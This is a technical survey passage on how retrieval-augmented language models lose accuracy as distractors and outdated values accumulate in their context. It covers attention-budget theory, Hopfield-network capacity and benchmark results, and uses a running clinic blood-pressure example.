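# Gradual and sudden failure in retrieval-augmented language models under interference

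## Interference in retrieval-augmented systems and the ways a system can fail

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents related to a question and adds them to a language model's input before the model answers. This lets the model use material that was not in its training data, such as a company's files or yesterday's news, and reduces invented answers. However, the search also brings in documents that are irrelevant, outdated or contradictory, and accuracy usually falls as these accumulate. It may fall a little with each extra document, or hold steady for a while and then drop sharply. These two patterns call for different precautions.

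### From query to answer

A clinic might use a retrieval-augmented assistant to answer questions from patients' files. One file holds three blood-pressure readings: 152/94 in January, 141/88 in March, after the doctor prescribed a drug, and 128/82 in June. In July, a nurse needs the current value. The system works in four steps.

1. The nurse types a query: what is this patient's current blood pressure?
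2. The retriever, which is the search component, compares the query with the passages in the file. A common type, the dense retriever, turns the query and each passage into a list of numbers (an embedding) and ranks the passages by how close their numbers lie to those of the query. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the top results.
3. The system pastes the highest-ranked passages, the query and its standing instructions into one text. This text is the context: everything the model receives for this one answer.
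4. The model processes the context and writes "128/82".

The June note is the gold passage, the retrieved passage that contains the correct answer. A passage that does not help answer the question is a distractor. All three notes resemble the query about equally, so similarity alone does not favour the June note. Besides the context, the model can also draw on its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training.

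### Where the trouble enters

The retriever may return the January and March notes and miss the June one. The best the model can then do is decline to answer. *VELD-QA* (2026), a dataset of questions about long documents, measures the effect of such misses by comparing each model's score on retrieved pages with its score on the gold pages alone. For the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, the gap was 35 to 39 points when the top three retrieved pages lacked a gold page and only 1.9 to 4.2 points when they included every one, so the main risk for these models is a retrieval miss. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, lost 25.9 and 19.9 points even with every gold page in the context. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. In the clinic example, the model would cite the June note but give a different figure.

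Losses like Gemini's are examples of interference, in which accuracy falls because other material in the context or memory competes with the material that holds the answer. Competition can also cause the retriever to miss the right document. *The Interference Gap* (2026) compares RAG with human memory and describes the problem they share as one cue activating several candidates at once. It notes that a specific document becomes harder to find as more documents share its topic.

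Interference from competing content harms recall in a way that extra length alone does not explain. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, separated the two effects using GPT-J, a small open model. He gave it a list of ten facts such as "Paul has a guitar", then some intervening text, then a query about one of the facts. When the intervening text was just "Humpty Dumpty" repeated, recall declined slowly as the text grew longer. Ten new facts in the same place reduced recall much more, especially when they concerned the same people (such as "Paul is a physicist"), although none of them contradicted the original list. GPT-J is far behind current models, so the size of the effect does not carry over to them.

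Some distractors compete harder than others. A hard distractor resembles the question or its topic closely enough to pass for evidence. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, turned this into a measurement. They gave a model a question $q$ with a single irrelevant passage $p$, told it to abstain if the passage held no answer, and defined the distracting effect as

$$DE_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{abstain} \mid q, p).$$

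The researchers classed distractor passages scoring above 0.8 as hard and those scoring below 0.2 as weak. They placed these distractors next to the gold passage and tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. A weak distractor lowered accuracy by between 0.5 and about 5 points, while a hard one lowered it by about 6 to 11 points, including 6 points for the largest model.

Amiraz and colleagues had a model write four types of passage. Those that merely discussed a related topic were the least distracting, and those that offered a wrong answer with a disclaimer were on average the most. In the clinic's file, a leaflet about salt would be a weak distractor, while a line such as "the patient thinks the pharmacy measured 135/85" would be a strong one because it supplies a rival number. Better search reduces the misses that were so damaging in *VELD-QA*, but the same experiments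 found that stronger retrieval, and reranking in particular, made the irrelevant passages that still got through more distracting.

Documents can also contradict each other. Suppose a hospital letter copies the June reading of 128/82 as 182/82. Two passages then look like the gold passage, and nothing in the wording shows which is the copy. The context can also contradict the model's parametric knowledge. If the clinic's protocol counts anything from 130/80 upward as high, the original June reading is high because its lower figure is 82. A model trained mostly on text that uses the 140/90 threshold may answer that the reading is normal, even with the protocol in its context.

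An out-of-date value is a subtler case, because the January note was correct when the doctor wrote it and only its date disqualifies it. Psychologists distinguish two directions of interference. In proactive interference, earlier values disturb recall of the latest one, so the nurse asks for the current reading and gets January's. In retroactive interference, later values disturb recall of the first, so she asks what the pressure was before treatment and gets June's. Each further reading adds to the interference load, which is the measured amount of competing material. Experiments with streams of changing values raise this load step by step, while in other experiments the load is the share of misleading documents.

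### Written reasoning and stored memories

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. For the nurse's question, the model might write that the file has three readings, that the latest is from June, and that the June reading is 128/82. It then answers with both this reasoning and the documents in its context. Amiraz and colleagues list a version of this method, in which the model first identifies the relevant passages, among the known remedies for distraction. The remedy can fail if the model copies the outdated reading, 141/88, into its reasoning early on, because that value then appears in both the documents and the model's own reasoning.

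Reasoning models are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer, whether or not the user asks for one. Such a model might compare the dates, notice that 182/82 does not fit the trend and suspect a copying error. Or it might build an elaborate theory on the swapped digits. Each additional step is another chance to discard a distractor or pick one up, and benchmarks that put reasoning models into deliberately noisy contexts measure which effect is larger.

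A memory store holds records outside the model. An agent (a language model that works through a task in several steps, often with tools) writes these records and retrieves them later. The clinic's assistant might store "blood pressure 152/94, high" in January but only "blood pressure improved" in June, so the current number is lost before anyone asks for it. *MINTEval* (2026) tested the effect of distraction on a model that receives the full text, a RAG system and a memory agent named Mem-α by inserting one, three or five irrelevant sentences between the facts of simple test stories. All three generally performed worse as sentences were added. The steepest decline occurred in the RAG system when the sentences came from novels, because the retriever fetched these more often even though they looked nothing like the surrounding facts. A human reader would easily dismiss such sentences, so the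 difficulty of a distractor seems to depend on which component has to reject it.

### Graceful degradation

Computer engineers had the idea of gradual failure early. Anderson, Hoffman and colleagues (1962), in *D825*, described a modular military computer in which the loss of a module "permits normal operation to continue, perhaps at a reduced rate". Neumann, Goldberg and colleagues (1973), in *A Study of Fault-Tolerant Computing*, wrote that a well-structured system "facilitates graceful degradation of performance" and that crashes may be "gradual or sudden". Neural-network researchers of the 1980s applied the idea to networks that recall a memory from a partly wrong cue, where errors do not prevent correct recall unless they make the cue match some other memory better.

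For a retrieval-augmented system, graceful degradation means a decline roughly in step with the interference load, with useful content partly preserved. Abrupt failure means a large loss over a small increase in load, or a switch between near-perfect and near-zero runs, a run being one complete attempt at the task. Both definitions bundle several properties that need not go together. Four questions pull them apart:

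1. What shape does average accuracy follow as the interference load rises?
2. How far do runs at the same load differ from one another?
3. Does useful content survive, in the reasoning or in the answer?
4. Does the system signal that it has failed?

### The shape of the average

Whether the failure looks gradual or sudden depends on how one draws the axis. Suppose the patient takes a reading at home every day, so outdated readings pile up, and the assistant's accuracy on the current reading falls as follows.

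| Outdated readings in the context | Accuracy | Points lost since the row above | Points lost per added reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | | |
| 30 | 60% | 30 | 1.1 |
| 300 | 30% | 30 | 0.11 |

This decline is log-linear, meaning that accuracy falls by the same number of points each time the load is multiplied by the same factor. If the pattern also holds between the rows, accuracy at load $n$ is $90 - 30\log_{10}(n/3)$, and every doubling of the load lowers accuracy by about 9 points, so going from 3 outdated readings to 6 does as much damage as going from 150 to 300. The decline looks steady on a logarithmic axis, where 3, 30 and 300 are equally spaced and the result is a straight line, but on an ordinary axis the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, with half of the total loss in the first 9% of the range.

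Neither drawing is wrong, and neither shows a threshold load below which the system is safe. A clinic whose files normally hold three old readings is on the steep part of the curve and should care about each one, while another ten would barely affect an archive with hundreds.

Measured curves can fall most steeply at the start. *UTILMEM* (2026), a benchmark of memory for long conversations, kept all the relevant sessions in the context and added irrelevant ones. Answer quality fell steadily, and most of the damage came from the first additions. But a steep start does not make a curve log-linear. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o had to find one fact in a passage that also contained decoy values. Accuracy was 100% with 100 surrounding sentences and 80% with both 300 and 1,000. A log-linear decline would have lowered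 accuracy by roughly another 22 points between 300 and 1,000 sentences.

In paper titles, "catastrophic" often describes how large a drop is, not how suddenly it happens. The fall from 90% to 30% in the table would be called catastrophic, even though it is gradual and takes a hundredfold increase in load. No one would use the word for a system that loses 5 points when a single document is added and nothing afterwards, although that failure is sudden.

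### The spread between runs

Two systems can both average 50% accuracy but fail in very different ways. Suppose a nurse asks each system for the current readings of ten patients at once, and the clinic repeats the test twenty times. One system might get five of the ten readings right in every run, while the other gets all ten right in half the runs and none right in the rest.

The difference affects how much of the output a user has to check. Suppose the nurse checks one answer against the paper file and finds it correct. With the all-or-nothing system, she then knows that the other nine are correct too, but with the half-right system only four of them are, and she has to check all nine to find out which.

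Averaging across runs can make sudden failures look gradual. Suppose each run either works or fails completely. If one run in ten fails at a low load, three in ten at a higher load and five in ten at a still higher one, the average score falls from 90% to 70% to 50%, even though no individual run degraded gradually. Distinguishing gradual from sudden failure requires repeated runs at the same load and the full distribution of their scores, because even a precise mean can't separate the two.

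### What survives, and whether anyone can tell

Most tests mark an answer right or wrong, which discards information about how wrong it is. Suppose the assistant wrongly answers 141/88. If its reasoning lists all three readings with their dates, the nurse can spot the error and find the right value in seconds, but she can't if the reasoning never mentions June. Both answers score zero. The Gemini errors in *VELD-QA* are mostly recoverable because the model cited the page containing the correct value, though this only helps users who open the page.

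People are more likely to notice a failure if there is a warning, which can be a refusal to answer, an expression of doubt, or a low probability that the model assigns to its answer. A silent failure is a wrong answer given without any sign of doubt. Neumann and colleagues made the same distinction for hardware in 1973, when they separated detected errors, which trigger a recovery procedure, from undetected ones, whose effects may spread through the system.

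Interference can easily cause silent failure because the competing material supplies answers of the right type. Every wrong answer that GPT-4o gave in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* was a decoy value from the passage, so none would have looked out of place. Amiraz and colleagues also found little hesitation. When Llama-3.1-8B had only an irrelevant passage, its probability of answering was below 0.2 or above 0.8 in 72% of cases, so it usually either rejected or accepted the passage firmly. A nurse can work with an assistant that answers half of her questions correctly and declines the rest, but one that answers them all and is right 80% of the time would give her a wrong blood pressure for one patient in five, in the same format as the correct readings.

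## Theory: why a few misleading documents can do most of the damage

A language model draws on its context through a mechanism called attention. The total amount of attention is fixed, so when one passage gets more, the others get less. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, argued from this that the first few hard distractors (highly misleading passages) should cause most of the damage and later ones should add little. They tested this prediction on contexts of up to 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

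### How attention divides its budget

A model contains many attention heads, small units that each carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model is about to write its answer, a head computes a query vector from the current token, and a key vector and a value vector from every token so far. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score $z_j$, which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

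$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{\ell} e^{z_\ell}}$$

The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by $\alpha_j$. The weights always add up to 1.

The exponential turns small differences in score into large differences in weight. Suppose each document is a single token, and a head in the clinic's assistant gives the June note a score of 5, the March note 4 and a leaflet about salt 1. The June note gets 72% of the weight, the March note 27% and the leaflet 1%. Adding ten more leaflets with a score of 1 would lower the June note's share to 64%. Adding one note with a score of 4 instead, such as January's, would lower it to 57%.

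### What is left for the gold passage

The same reasoning works for a long context. Let the gold passage have $T_g$ tokens, each with the score $z^*$, and let the distractors have $T_d$ tokens in total. A share $p$ of these belongs to hard distractors, whose scores lie below $z^*$ by a small margin $\Delta_h$. The rest belongs to weaker distractors with a larger margin $\Delta_e$. The question and instructions add $T_o$ tokens with a margin $\Delta_o$. The gold passage's share of the attention is

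$$f(p) = \frac{T_g e^{z^*}}{T_g e^{z^*} + (1-p)\,T_d\, e^{z^*-\Delta_e} + p\,T_d\, e^{z^*-\Delta_h} + T_o\, e^{z^*-\Delta_o}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom by $T_g e^{z^*}$ gives

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c},$$

$$a = \frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_e}, \qquad b = \frac{T_d}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_h}, \qquad c = \frac{T_o}{T_g}e^{-\Delta_o}.$$

Since hard distractors have the smaller margin, $b$ is larger than $a$. Writing $D(p)$ for the denominator, the derivatives are

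$$f'(p) = -\frac{b-a}{D(p)^2} < 0, \qquad f''(p) = \frac{2(b-a)^2}{D(p)^3} > 0.$$

The first derivative is negative, so attention on the gold passage falls each time a hard distractor replaces a weaker one. The second derivative is positive, so the curve is convex, falling most steeply at $p = 0$ and then flattening. It flattens because each replacement adds the same amount to the denominator, an addition that matters less as the denominator grows.

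If a context has 128,000 distractor tokens and a gold passage of 125 tokens, it holds 1,024 distractor passages of the gold passage's length. With margins of 8.5 and 2.67 and $c = 0$, $a$ is about 0.21 and $b$ about 71. The gold passage gets 0.83 of the attention when none of the distractors are hard, 0.12 when a tenth are, and 0.014 when all are. About 87% of the loss therefore occurs as the hard share rises from zero to a tenth, and 18 hard passages out of 1,024 are enough to halve the gold passage's attention.

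Gao and colleagues' printed lemma omits $T_g$ from $a$, $b$ and $c$, which amounts to counting the gold passage as a single token. With the same margins, their version gives the gold passage only 0.04 of the attention before any hard distractors are added, and 97% of the loss occurs in the first tenth. The two versions differ more in short contexts. With 4,000 distractor tokens, 94% of the loss still occurs in the first tenth under the printed version, but only 26% does when $T_g$ is included. With $T_g$, the lemma therefore predicts early collapse only in long contexts.

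The margins in this example are within the ranges that Gao and colleagues measured in Llama-3.1-8B. Only about 1–2% of a model's heads are mainly responsible for finding relevant text, so the researchers used 50 questions to identify the heads with the highest scores on the gold passage, then measured the margins on 150 other questions. Weak distractors scored 7 to 10 points below the gold passage, and hard ones scored 2 to 3 points below. The gap between the two margins averaged 5.83, so one hard token adds as much to the denominator as $e^{5.83} \approx 340$ weak ones. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the average gap was 6.52.

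The gap in Llama-3.1-8B also shrank as hard distractors accumulated, from 8.0 when they made up 1% of the distractors to 4.1 when they made up 90%. The earliest hard distractors therefore have an even larger advantage than they would under a formula with fixed margins.

The calculated values illustrate a general shape and were not measured inside the model. At 128,000 tokens, the real weights were so small that they caused rounding problems, so the researchers compared raw scores instead. The calculated values also depend on setting $c$ to zero. If the question and instructions drew ten times as much attention as the gold passage, the first tenth would account for 45% of the loss instead of 87%.

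Another simplification is that all hard distractors get the same margin, although in practice some score much higher than others. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* builds its theory on the highest-scoring one. If the scores of $N$ distractors vary at random along a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest score grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The gold passage's score has to grow at the same rate to keep accuracy up. If it stays fixed, accuracy $A_N$ obeys

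$$A_N \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\,q^N,$$

where $a_0$ is the accuracy the model reaches without using the evidence and $q$ is the probability that one distractor scores too low to take over. This bound also falls fastest at the start and then levels off, here at $a_0$. However, it assumes that the model does no better than $a_0$ as soon as attention on the evidence drops below a fixed level. The formula fitted GPT-4o's results only loosely ($R^2 = 0.74$), and that fit used just four context sizes with ten trials each.

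### What happened to accuracy

Gao and colleagues tested four open models with 1 to 80 billion parameters on four question sets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA (whose questions require combining several facts). They fixed the context length at values between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens and filled the space around the gold passage with distractors in random order. The hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question, after GPT-4o mini removed any that contained the answer. The filler was either a few repeated sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue.") or random Wikipedia passages.

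Each combination of question set, length and share of hard distractors had 200 examples. GPT-4o mini judged the answers. In a manual check of 400 of its judgements, it had marked 17 correct answers wrong.

To measure how early the damage comes, the researchers divided the accuracy lost in the first tenth by the total loss. If $A(p)$ is the accuracy at a share $p$ of hard distractors, this drop ratio is

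$$R = \frac{A(0) - A(0.1)}{A(0) - A(1)}.$$

A straight line would give a ratio of 0.1. For Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, with 128,000 tokens and repeated sentences as filler, the ratio was 0.58. The paper's text attributes 0.58 to Qwen2.5-7B, but the accuracies in its tables give 0.63 for that model. In the same setting, the tabulated accuracies give 0.50 for the largest model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and 0.82 for the smallest, Llama-3.2-1B.

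The following table sets Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in this setting beside the attention calculated in the worked example.

| Share of hard distractors | Calculated attention on the gold passage | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 | 87.0% |
| 1% | 0.52 | 85.5% |
| 2% | 0.38 | 82.0% |
| 5% | 0.21 | 76.0% |
| 10% | 0.12 | 72.5% |
| 20% | 0.065 | 70.5% |
| 40% | 0.034 | 66.0% |
| 80% | 0.017 | 62.5% |
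| 100% | 0.014 | 62.0% |

From 1% upward, accuracy declines almost log-linearly. A line that starts at 85.5% and loses 3.6 points each time the share doubles stays within 2.5 points of every measured value, including those the table omits. With 200 examples, the standard error of each value is itself about 2.5 to 3.5 points. So the "plateau" in this case is the end of the decline, which looks flat but still loses about the same number of points per doubling.

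The pattern has exceptions. On PopQA, Qwen3-Next-80B's accuracy fell from 98.0% without hard distractors to 94.0% at a one-tenth share and 80.0% at the highest share. Its drop ratio was 0.22, so most of the loss came later. On HotpotQA with random Wikipedia passages as filler, accuracy at 128,000 tokens barely changed from start to end. Llama-3.1-8B went from 49.0% to 43.5% and then 48.0%, and Qwen3-Next-80B went from 69.0% to 67.0% and then 69.5%. The drop ratio is not meaningful in these cases because the total loss is close to zero. The random passages had already lowered Llama-3.1-8B's starting accuracy to 49.0%, compared with 70.0% when the filler was repeated sentences.

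Some of the shortest contexts showed no early drop either. At 4,000 tokens on Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 89.0% with no hard distractors, 89.5% when a tenth of the distractors were hard, and 82.5% when all of them were. This agrees better with the formula that keeps the gold passage's token count than with the printed one, although the differences are small enough for noise to matter.

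### Why accuracy and attention need not fall together

In the worked example, by the time hard distractors make up 1%, the gold passage has lost 38% of the attention it will lose in total, but Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy has fallen by only 6% of its total drop. At the other end of the range, the gold passage gets 1.4% of the attention and the model still answers 62% of the questions correctly, possibly because the rest of the attention is spread over 1,024 passages that don't share a wrong answer. With a margin of 2.67, the gold passage still gets about 14 times as much attention as any single hard distractor. The model may also have learned some of the answers in training, and it can still give these however little attention the gold passage gets.

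A model can also lose some attention to the relevant text before its answers get worse. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured both attention and performance in 126,473 trials with five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and Liu recorded how much the model's probability for the right number dropped when other text surrounded the statement. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this drop stayed near zero until attention on the statement fell to about 0.35, roughly half its usual level, and then grew steeply.

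In every model, the logarithm of attention predicted the loss better than attention did. If accuracy in the question-answering tests also followed the logarithm, 47% of the loss in the worked example would come in the first tenth. That is much closer than 87% to the drop ratios of 0.50 to 0.63 for the three larger models on Natural Questions. The comparison is only suggestive because Liu measured the probability of a number in a synthetic task and did not alter attention to see whether the loss changed.

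Liu's trials, with the length held at 2,048 tokens, also support the idea that the first rivals matter most. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single statement that gave the river a different code cut the probability of the right number to about a quarter, on a geometric average. Two rivals cut it to about a tenth, and six or more to about 3%. Statements about the codes of other things did little harm, despite having the same format. By contrast, *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* reports that records in the same format about other people lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 100% to 89% among 300 records, so records that share only a format with the right one can still compete with it when there are many of them.

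The shape of the curve does not prove that attention is the cause, because a system that picked at random among the values in its context would also lose the most accuracy when the first rival value was added. Its chance of being right would fall from 1 to 1/2 with the first rival, but only from 1/6 to 1/7 with the sixth.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) provides more direct evidence by changing the attention rule in a task that requires comparing the current letter with one several steps back. Performance normally declines as the distance grows, but the decline flattened when softmax was replaced with either sigmoid weights, which do not have to add up to 1, or a rule that keeps only the highest-scoring items. This suggests that the shared budget contributes to the decline, at least in that task.

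### Sharper attention and filtering

Sharpening attention lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions at every share of hard distractors, although it should help if these distractors do their damage by taking attention. Gao and colleagues divided every score by a temperature of $\tau = 0.9$ before applying softmax; any temperature below 1 widens all the margins. They attribute the drop in accuracy to the model having learned all its other computations with $\tau = 1$. The formula also predicts only a small benefit from this change. At a tenth hard distractors, attention on the gold passage would rise from 0.12 to 0.16, and reaching 0.5 would take a temperature of about 0.58.

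Mathematicians have found that attention can switch suddenly as its sharpness changes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, multiplied the attention scores by $\gamma \log n$ in a simplified model, where $n$ is the number of tokens. As $n$ grows without limit, attention spreads almost evenly over all tokens if $\gamma$ is below a critical value, and each token attends only to itself if $\gamma$ is above it. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, studied a fixed query among random keys and found that attention switches from averaging over nearby keys to selecting only the closest one. The sharpness at which this happens depends on how the keys closest to the query are distributed. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) also derives the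 critical sharpness from the attention scores instead of the context length alone.

These are true phase transitions, but they occur as the sharpness increases in an extremely long context. They don't imply that there is a critical share of misleading documents at a fixed sharpness.

Filtering, the more common remedy in practice, removes distractors but also shortens the context. Gao and colleagues separated these two effects with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In one series, they started with 131,000 tokens, 80% from hard distractors and 20% from random passages, and removed only hard distractors until 27,000 tokens remained, 3% of them from hard distractors. In a mirror-image series, they started with 20% from hard distractors and removed only random passages until hard distractors made up 97% of the tokens.

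As the context shrank to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both series. Removing hard distractors worked better only in the last step, which brought their share close to zero. The researchers also shortened the context while holding the share of hard distractors at 20%, 50% or 80%, and accuracy rose along nearly the same curve each time. Until hard distractors are almost gone, most of the gain from filtering therefore comes from the shorter context.

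The flat part of the attention curve explains some of this, since all three shares lie beyond the steepest part of the decline. But it does not explain why removing random passages helped so much. In the mirror-image series, about 26,000 tokens of hard distractors stayed in the context throughout, so the denominator should hardly have changed. Either length itself hurts performance, or random passages compete more strongly for attention than the repeated sentences whose margins the researchers had measured.

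Both seem to happen in the paper's tables, to a degree that depends on the model. On Natural Questions without hard distractors, going from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens of repeated sentences lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 16.5 points but Llama-3.1-8B's by only 2. Using random passages instead of repeated sentences at 128,000 tokens lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by another 23.5 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by another 4.5.

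Liu found no comparable drop in accuracy from length alone. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave the right code in at least 96% of trials, but contexts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens filled with rivals lowered its accuracy to between 11% and 21%. The two results are compatible because copying a number from a fixed sentence is much easier than answering a question from an encyclopedia passage, and Liu's contexts were a quarter as long. Liu also showed that one method of isolating the effect of length can mislead. At 32,000 tokens, hiding the neutral text from the model but keeping the gap in position numbers lowered accuracy by 46 points, whereas leaving the text visible did not lower it.

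Gao and colleagues recommend that people who build RAG systems favor precision over recall, keeping hard distractors out at the search stage rather than collecting many documents and filtering them later. But a stricter search also loses gold passages more often, and the *VELD-QA* results showed how damaging such misses are. In the theory from *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, a filter improves the theory's bound on accuracy only if the added risk of losing the evidence is smaller than the gain from having fewer competitors.

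### An early loss is different from a capacity threshold

These curves show abrupt failure only if a tenth counts as a small increase in load. At 128,000 tokens, a tenth is about 100 hard passages, far more than an ordinary RAG system puts into a prompt. Such a system usually works with a handful of passages that all resemble the query. With the margins of the worked example and no weak distractors, the gold passage would get 0.59 of the attention with ten hard passages and 0.42 with twenty, which is a gradual decline.

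The curves also have no safe threshold for an operator to stay below, because a convex curve is steepest at zero. The tolerance that Liu found could produce thresholds for individual questions, but averaging over questions with stronger and weaker distractors would blur them. Some laboratory tests with changing values have produced both near-perfect and near-zero runs at the same load. The smooth formula doesn't explain this split, which the researchers attribute to a winner-take-all process.

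Classical associative memories have a threshold. A Hopfield network consists of $N$ simple units, each on or off, and stores patterns in the strengths of the connections between units. When it starts from a damaged pattern, the units update one another until they settle, ideally on the stored original. In *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) calculated what happens in very large networks as the number of stored random patterns grows.

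The network can store up to about $0.138N$ patterns and recall each with at most 1.5% of its units wrong. Beyond that limit, it has no stable state resembling a stored pattern. A network with a million units would recall 130,000 patterns almost perfectly, but if it stored 145,000, it would fail on all of them. There are so few errors just below the limit that they give hardly any warning. Misleading documents produce nearly the opposite curve, where the first few cause a large loss and adding more changes little.

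The comparison is tempting because attention and associative memory share some mathematics. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, replaced the on-off units with continuous numbers and derived the update rule

$$\xi^{\text{new}} = X\,\text{softmax}(\beta X^{\top}\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the current state, the columns of $X$ are the stored patterns and $\beta$ sets the sharpness. Apart from the learned matrices that produce queries, keys and values, this is the attention mechanism of a language model, with the state as the query and the patterns as the keys. Such a network can store a number of random patterns that grows exponentially with the dimension of the vectors, so the limit of $0.138N$ does not apply to it.

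Retrieval depends instead on how well a pattern is separated from the others. Ramsauer and colleagues define a pattern's separation as its dot product with itself minus its highest dot product with any other pattern. Their bound on the retrieval error grows in proportion to the number of other patterns and shrinks exponentially with the separation. Likewise, the term $b$ in the attention formula grows with the number of distractor tokens and shrinks exponentially with their margin. When several patterns are similar to each other but far from the rest, the network can settle on their average. In the clinic's case, it would blend the three blood-pressure notes instead of returning the one from June. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) attributes part of this problem to softmax and shows that sparse alternatives allow exact retrieval while keeping exponential capacity.

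Most of the capacity results do not carry over to language models. They assume random patterns, whereas a search engine selects passages that resemble the query and therefore one another. A Hopfield network repeats one update until it settles, but a language model passes the text once through many layers, each with different heads and learned matrices. The language model also keeps every document in its context as separate keys and values, so documents do not overwrite one another as patterns do in a classical network's connections. The 1985 result therefore cannot be used to calculate a critical number of documents for a language model, and a model's tolerance for misleading text has to be measured on the model itself.

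## Laboratory tests with streams of changing values

A list of values that keep changing is about the simplest test of a model's tolerance for outdated material. It requires no search engine or outside knowledge, and the right answer is always in the context, yet models have failed it both gradually and suddenly. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found that accuracy declined log-linearly when they shuffled the updates but collapsed in a single step when they didn't. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, found that accuracy at the same load could be near-perfect in some runs and near zero in others. Some newer reasoning models make no errors on simple versions of the task, but GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still failed more than half the time when each update depended on earlier ones.

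### How the task works

In the clinic, a stream might look like this:

pressure: 152/94; weight: 81; pulse: 88; pressure: 141/88; pulse: 79; weight: 79; pressure: 128/82; weight: 78; pulse: 74

The keys are pressure, weight and pulse, and each has three updates, counting the first value. The researcher tests proactive interference by asking for the latest values (128/82, 78 and 74) and retroactive interference by asking for the first ones (152/94, 81 and 88).

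Wang and Sun asked models only for the latest value of each key. They used 46 keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", and gave each one 3 to 400 updates, so the longest stream had 18,400 key-value pairs. The values were words from the key's category, such as "Braque" and "Pollock" for visual art. The prompt listed the keys both before and after the stream, and the model had to report all 46 latest values in one answer. Its score was the share of values it reported correctly. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, and the experiments ended in May 2025.

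### Shuffled and ordered streams

In the shuffled streams, updates to different keys were mixed at random. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled. Medium-sized and large models both started with perfect accuracy. At 400 updates, all but one of the medium-sized models scored 0%, while the large models were still fairly accurate.

When Wang and Sun presented the updates in strict sequence instead, accuracy stayed near-perfect up to a threshold and then dropped to near zero. Each model had its own threshold, and larger models in the same family had higher ones.

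Gradual and sudden failure may be compatible. In a long shuffled stream with 46 keys, the latest values of all the keys are spread over about the last 200 pairs, so some keys last changed just before the question and others much earlier. If each key fails suddenly at its own threshold, the average over the 46 keys still declines gradually. Wang and Sun did not test this explanation.

Whether accuracy falls gradually or suddenly depends on more than the order of the updates. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) repeated the test with three small open models and a single key, such as one person's favourite animal, which leaves nothing to shuffle. Qwen2.5-7B got at least 96% right with up to 32 updates, then fell to 81% at 64. Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini declined more gradually and began to decline after far fewer updates. Mistral-7B had fallen to 44% at 16 updates.

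Compressing the models to 4 bits per parameter, a common way to run them on cheaper hardware, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at 64 updates from 81% to 68%. Its average accuracy over all loads and keys fell by only about one point, so the average alone would not have revealed the larger drop at 64 updates.

### Separating load from length

More updates also make the context longer, so Wang and Sun ran a version with a fixed length. Every stream had 46 keys with either 125 or 350 updates each, and only the number of keys the model had to report varied. Accuracy again declined roughly log-linearly. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when it had to report two keys, but was right less than 5% of the time with all 46.

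This rules out length as the only cause, but it doesn't isolate the effect of outdated values. Going from two reported keys to 46 increased the number of values the model had to find for one answer, but not the number of outdated values per key.

Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, made a cleaner comparison by keeping the number of lines fixed and varying how many gave outdated values for the same variable. They asked for a single value. With no outdated values, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly always right. In prompts of 20 lines, two outdated values lowered its accuracy to 91% and eight lowered it to 51%. In prompts of 80 lines, the same numbers of outdated values lowered it to 70% and 38%. So outdated values reduce accuracy even at a fixed length, and they reduce it more in longer prompts.

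However, the load at which a model fails depends heavily on the test's set-up, so a limit found in one version of the task can't be applied to another. Qwen2.5-7B coped with 31 outdated words in Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati's test but failed about half the time with eight outdated numbers in Guo and colleagues' test. A likely reason is that Guo and colleagues placed unrelated lines among the updates, but neither study tested whether this caused the difference.

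Wang and Sun also made the values longer by joining several words into one string. With 20 updates per key and ten-word values, every model's score fell below 40%. They interpret this as evidence that all kinds of load draw on one limited resource, as in human working memory. A simpler explanation is that longer strings give a model more chances to make a copying error.

### Which wrong answers the models give

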